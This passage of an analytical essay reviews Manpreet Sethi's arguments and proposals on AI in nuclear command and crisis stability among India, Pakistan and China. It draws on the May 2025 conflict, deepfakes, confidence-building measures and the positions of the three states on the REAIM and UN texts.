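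The documented role of AI is much smaller. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni of the Indian army said the army had used AI to combine intelligence and identify threats during the fighting. Ladwig describes Indian air-defence networks that merged data from sensors, electronic intelligence and civilian reports into one picture. Sethi expects AI to do this kind of work, but ordinary software can do it too. There is no public evidence that an AI system led either government to escalate.

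Fabricated media played a more visible part. During the conflict, a deepfake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appearing to admit the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in the Senate by citing a British newspaper's front page that turned out to be fake. These cases support Sethi's concern that false material can reach the media and senior politicians, though neither is known to have changed a military decision.

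### Restraint and confidence

In her chapter for Golani, Sethi credits better ISR and precision weapons with making a restrained use of force possible. India could hit chosen buildings deep inside Pakistan with less risk to civilians, without sending in an army, and could stop quickly. She lists these capabilities among six factors, along with clear political aims, India's no-first-use doctrine and a world more tolerant of military action.

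This is more hopeful than Sethi's 2024 warning about leaders who use force "while believing that any escalation can be controlled". Yet her 2025 chapter confirms part of that warning. She writes that India's capabilities "increased the confidence of the political leadership to approve the use of force", and she now describes that confidence as an achievement.

The conflict supports both views. India chose restrained targets on the first night and did not attack Pakistan's air defences before the opening strikes, even though this exposed its own aircraft. Ladwig notes that India then absorbed its losses without immediately retaliating. Its leaders had also taken two weeks to prepare their response to the Pahalgam attack, so modern surveillance and fast weapons clearly did not force them to hurry.

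But restraint in each strike did not keep the conflict small. Within four days India went from attacking militant sites to air bases across Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister called the threat of nuclear war "clear and present", and Pakistan announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons, then denied it. Sethi writes that reports of nuclear rhetoric alarmed American officials enough to end their hands-off approach. She accepts that American involvement has helped end crises since 1998, even though India rejects mediation. The two countries' need for outside help suggests that precision weapons were not enough to control escalation.

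The strikes near nuclear sites are the most worrying part. Sethi says India sent a powerful signal by deliberately hitting conventional targets close to nuclear command or storage sites. Ladwig says India deliberately avoided targets near nuclear sites, but he also reports strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near the Murid and Sargodha air bases. The Sargodha complex reputedly holds some of Pakistan's warheads. He finds no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, and notes that Indian officials have kept silent about these strikes.

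If Sethi is right about the signal, India was relying on Pakistan to understand it. Pakistani commanders might have concluded that India could destroy their nuclear forces but had chosen not to, or just as easily that India had begun destroying them. The second reading would have put them under immediate pressure to "use them or lose them", and they would have had little time to decide which reading was right in the middle of an air campaign. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, which shows that it did not act on the worst reading, but this does not show that the signal was safe.

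*Strategic Assurance Dilemma*, a seminar announcement from Harvard's Belfer Center, imagines the May 2025 crisis repeating ten years later, with faster missiles and AI-assisted advice. It argues that with AI, each side will know more about what the other can do but find it harder to know why the other is doing it. A government that is holding back could then appear to be preparing an attack. This argument fits Sethi's account of how adversaries assume the worst in a crisis, though it is not hers.

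The May 2025 conflict only partly supports the dilemma. Studies that Ladwig cites report that Indian officials told Pakistan the first strikes were confined to militant sites, and Pakistan retaliated anyway. Later, because Pakistan had denied its drone raids, its public saw India's attacks on radars as unprovoked. Anger, secrecy and national pride, which all predate AI, made reassurance difficult. AI could make it harder by detecting more movements that each side then has to explain. It could also help by confirming that an enemy's army has stayed in its barracks, as both armies largely did in May 2025.

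India's policy since the conflict may shorten the next crisis more than any software would. Its government now says it will treat a terrorist attack as an act of war and will not distinguish between terrorists and a government that sponsors them. Sethi infers that future targets could include Pakistan's armed forces from the start. She compares the two countries to Schelling's two cars approaching a crossroads, with Pakistan speeding up and expecting India to brake. India, she writes, is now signalling that it might not slow down. She presents this as a way to make Pakistan share the burden of restraint, but it is hard to reconcile with her praise for Kennedy, who looked for a way to slow a crisis down.

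## Her proposals for reducing the risk

Sethi expects armed forces to use more AI and trust it more, so she doesn't ask them to give it up. In the January 2026 brief, she proposes seven "commonsensical" steps that would keep AI out of the most dangerous places and slow it down elsewhere. They apply to any nuclear-armed state. She doesn't match each step to a danger, so the table's second and third columns are an inference from the rest of the brief.

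| Measure | Danger it addresses | Can one state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect launch command from warning and decision-support systems (an "air gap") | An intruder or a software error reaches the launch system | Yes |
| Use AI only to support decisions, and possibly bar it from drawing up options | Leaders defer to the machine | Yes |
| Ban autonomous weapons that deliver nuclear warheads | Nobody can stop a weapon after a mistake | Yes, though rivals may not follow |
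| Let people step in and slow the process at every stage | Fighting moves faster than political decisions | Yes, but a faster rival may gain an advantage |
| Ban AI that can maliciously manipulate data in nuclear command systems | False warnings and forged orders | It can promise, but its own protection depends on rivals |
| Ban cyberattacks on nuclear command and crisis channels | A state fears losing its ability to retaliate | It can promise, but its own protection depends on rivals |
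| Keep trusted crisis channels, both electronic and human | One side misreads an accident or a fake | No |

Sethi writes that all seven proposals would help even if only one state adopted them, as long as it was fairly open about doing so. She would prefer agreements but thinks they look difficult at present. Her claim holds best for the first four. An air gap protects the country that installs it, whatever its rivals do. A hotline works only if the other side takes part, and a government that gives up cyberattacks on a rival's command system gains only indirectly, because a less frightened rival is less likely to fire early.

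An air gap would not keep out bad information, because an officer could read a mistaken assessment on one screen and report it to the prime minister. Supporting a decision is also hard to separate from drawing up options. Software that ranks twenty possible targets influences the choice even if a colonel writes the final list.

Sethi has also given India advice that is in tension with these proposals. In her July 2025 chapter for Golani, she urged the country to invest in "AI-driven platforms for intelligence gathering, signal analysis, and decision-making", partly to improve response times. She was writing about the armed forces in general, so this does not directly contradict the brief, but the brief warns that faster conventional operations leave leaders less time to think.

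The biggest gap in the list is that none of the seven measures limits the use of AI to find hidden missiles and submarines, even though Sethi's first worry is that AI could expose them. Such a limit would be very hard to write, because the same satellites and software are also used to watch armies and ships. Her regional proposals address this fear in other ways.

### Promises that nobody can check

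Sethi concedes that "none of this can, of course, be verifiable." Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what software does inside a bunker. A government that let inspectors examine the software would give away secrets, and it could install a different version after they left.

She relies on self-interest instead, arguing that no state benefits from making a nuclear-armed rival afraid of losing its weapons. This is convincing for automated launch, which a government has its own reasons to avoid, but less so for cyberattacks. Spying on a rival's command system could give early warning of an attack, and an intruder who is only listening may look just like one who is preparing to shut the system down. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the other of cheating.

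Slowing decisions down is also harder in Southern Asia than the brief suggests. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan had only 30–45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. That leaves hardly any time for a second check. To gain a pause, the government would have to be willing to wait until the missile had landed before deciding how to respond.

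### Measures for the region

Sethi wrote in 2022 that the three countries had no prospect of agreeing to limit the number of their weapons, so she concentrated on communication. She wanted permanently staffed hotlines for quickly explaining events such as India's accidental missile launch that year, or militants' attempt to hijack a Pakistani warship in 2014. She also proposed talks on doctrine, at first between unofficial experts, and joint studies of what would happen if deterrence failed. Think tanks or the three countries' nuclear training centres could run these studies. Leaders could take part in simulations, and films and music could help the public understand the danger.

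In 2025 she added that India and Pakistan need contacts beyond those between their national security advisers and their directors general of military operations. Former diplomats and senior journalists used to carry messages through friends on the other side, but these friendships are disappearing because the countries have cut so many ties. Private channels give leaders room to compromise while their publics demand more force. They could also help with deepfakes, since a trusted acquaintance can say that a video is false before either government comments. That use is an inference, but it fits the 2026 brief's proposal for human as well as electronic channels.

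Her 2024 proposals are more ambitious. Sethi wants states to renounce launch on warning and launch under attack, the policies of firing before an enemy's attack is over. She also wants them to keep authority over nuclear weapons centralised, and to promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems or the satellites that support them. Unofficial war games could weaken the belief that a nuclear war can stay limited. She would like every nuclear-armed state to adopt no first use, which by her count means persuading seven of the nine.

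She asks whether India and Pakistan could manage something like the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe at the end of the Cold War, while also allowing for India's needs against China. The aim would be to ease the fear of conventional defeat that leads to threats to use nuclear weapons first. She calls this "extremely complicated". She admits that her 2024 ideas may seem far-fetched, but thinks it worth keeping them in reserve until governments are ready.

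Of all these measures, renouncing launch on warning would do the most to reduce the danger from AI errors. If no government fires on a warning, a false alarm from software cannot by itself set off a nuclear launch. But Su and colleagues describe signs that China and India are moving toward launch on warning. A retired officer of China's rocket force said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. India now keeps some Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews fit the warheads in advance, and has reportedly negotiated to buy a long-range Russian warning radar. Neither country has announced a launch-on-warning policy, and both could also use such equipment for slower retaliation.

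### Openness and hiding places

Sethi's 2022 paper also recommends openness about how nuclear forces would survive an attack, to ease the pressure to "use them or lose them". AI makes such openness riskier. If a country announces that it has exactly 50 mobile launchers, a rival whose software has located 50 will know that it has found them all. Photographs of real launchers could also help engineers train software to tell them from decoys.

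In her 2026 brief, Sethi relies on uncertainty to deter attackers, and openness would also reduce that uncertainty. In her 2025 chapter, she recommends protecting India's arsenal through "deception, mobility, dispersal and defences". A government could still disclose that it has backup command posts, or how often its submarines go to sea, while keeping numbers and locations secret. But Sethi doesn't say how much detail she would publish, and a rival might not believe general assurances.

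### Which weapons calm a crisis

The 2022 paper sorts weapons by their effect on stability. Sethi counts silos, nuclear missile submarines and robust command systems as stabilising because they help a country retaliate. She calls missile defences, missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) and larger numbers of warheads "retrograde".

MIRVs are a problem because they favour whoever shoots first. For example, if India wanted to aim two warheads at each of 50 Pakistani launchers, it would need 100 single-warhead missiles but only 25 that carried four warheads each. Those 25 missiles would also be tempting targets, because destroying one on the ground would eliminate four warheads.

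On Sethi's list, China's submarines and silos count as stabilising, but its growing stock of warheads and its MIRVs do not. It is doubtful that silos are stabilising, however. They can force an attacker to use many warheads, but they cannot move, so their owner may feel pressure to launch the missiles in them before an attack arrives. Su and colleagues note that the United States cites China's silo-building as evidence of a shift towards launch on warning.

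Pakistan has tested MIRVs, which Su and colleagues describe partly as a response to improved Indian missile defences. Sethi lists both weapons as harmful, and in this case the defences encouraged the MIRVs. A Pakistani missile submarine would be stabilising by the same standard. But in 2025 she presents Pakistan's wish for nuclear weapons at sea as part of a build-up that India should expect, and does not mention any benefit to stability.

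India is the hardest case for her proposals. In 2022 she wrote that it had made no official statement about acquiring MIRVs. India tested an Agni-5 missile with multiple warheads in March 2024, and a year later, in her chapter for Golani, she called the deployment of such missiles a "critical" capability. She also wanted more air and missile defences. She had therefore come to recommend for India two of the three things she had listed as harmful, although she still saw no need to panic about the number of warheads.

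Multiple warheads could help India's small retaliatory force get through Chinese defences, and India's no-first-use pledge implies that it would not fire them first. But Pakistan does not trust that pledge, and Sethi does not explain why these weapons would destabilise the region if China or Pakistan had them but not if India did.

### Why the governments do not talk

China's refusal to hold nuclear talks with India, Pakistan's wish to include conventional forces and India's need to arm against China block most of this agenda. Domestic politics makes things worse, because Sethi says no leader in the three countries has thought nuclear risk reduction worth any political capital, and nationalism makes a peace proposal look weak. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into arms control, but she sees no such shared fear in Southern Asia. She blames China and Pakistan for using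 nuclear risk to strengthen deterrence, but admits that India has not tried to approach either about reducing it.

In *Nuclear 'Fail-Safe' Reviews and Risk Reduction Approaches in South Asia*, the Pakistani scholar Sultan (2025) puts more of the blame on India. He says talks between the two countries on nuclear confidence-building have been on hold since 2012 because India is reluctant to engage. He also reports that several senior Pakistani officials believe India fired the BrahMos missile deliberately in 2022 to test Pakistan's defences. A hotline would have helped only if these officials had been willing to believe India's explanation.

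### Smaller steps

Sultan's own proposal is that each country review its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch, which it could do without an agreement. An American commission carried out such a review after 1990 and recommended more than 50 changes. Governments could keep the findings secret. A secret review would do little to reassure a rival, but it could still prevent such a launch.

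Sultan also argues that India's progress in hypersonic weapons, AI and cyber operations pushes Pakistan to make sure its weapons will always fire when ordered, even if that weakens the controls that prevent launches without an order. Sethi's measures mostly strengthen those controls, so Pakistan would want to know that they did not make its retaliation less certain.

In the March 2026 APLN commentary, Sahar Khan proposes that India and Pakistan set up a special channel for drone incidents, because ordinary hotlines depend on people having time to work out who launched what. Air-defence crews would follow "pause-and-verify" rules, which require a second confirmation before an automated system takes on more targets during an unclear alert. She also wants both governments to reaffirm human control of nuclear launch and to agree informally not to conduct cyber operations near each other's nuclear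 command systems.

Khan's proposals fit the drone battles of May 2025 better than Sethi's seven measures do, and pausing over a drone is less risky than pausing over a possible nuclear missile. But the proposals leave out China, and an air-defence crew facing hundreds of drones may not have time to confirm each target.

Su and colleagues suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which they think no country yet operates. They note that the ban might have to cover every weapon that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, since a government could otherwise claim that its system was only conventional. They also propose national declarations on AI in nuclear forces and hotlines for AI incidents, which they think would particularly suit India and Pakistan.

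Their most useful addition is a set of rules for military behaviour, modelled on the 1972 and 1989 Soviet-American agreements on incidents at sea and dangerous military activities. One example they give of what such rules might cover is a test in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. The proposal begins to fill the surveillance gap in Sethi's list. Rules could keep drones and ships away from submarines, and the other side could observe whether they were followed, but nobody could check what software later did with the sonar recordings.

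### Where the three governments stand

Public commitments to human control have come mainly through the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits and the United Nations. None of the texts in the table is a treaty.

| Text | India | Pakistan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit, *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
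| A Coruña summit, *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

The Seoul text included a point on keeping human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Sethi writes that only three of its signatories were nuclear weapon states: the United States, Britain and France. Her count is correct if the term means the five states the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but it leaves out Pakistan, the one country in her region that endorsed the text.

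Support fell at the next summit. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration at the close, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, including Pakistan but not India, China or the United States. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, said it was unclear whether there would be another summit.

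The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, is closer to what Sethi wants. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) records that India, Pakistan and China abstained, while the other six nuclear-armed states voted against it.

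These votes do not reliably indicate policy on launch decisions, because Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution even though all three had endorsed human control in Seoul. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the United Nations record lists none of the three Southern Asian states as opposing or abstaining.

India's position is the least clear. Saalman found that Indian envoys refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, though those interviews date from 2018. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, compared resolution 80/23 with an Indian statement to the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 and concluded that both place human judgement at the core of nuclear decisions. On autonomous weapons, India said at UN talks in May 2025 that human judgement was essential, but wanted any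 rules to exclude uncrewed vehicles. Pakistan favours binding limits on autonomous weapons.

China made its clearest commitment in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sethi cites this statement in her brief as a sign of progress. But in an arms control paper published two months before her brief, the Chinese government returned to an older, vaguer promise to keep "relevant weapons systems" under human control. To Saalman, this suggests that China's position is ambiguous and could change. The paper neither renounced nor built on the 2024 statement.

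The joint statement was also narrower than Sethi's proposals, which cover the systems that advise leaders and carry their messages. Shanahan calls the statement encouraging but warns that it draws attention away from AI in the rest of the nuclear command system.
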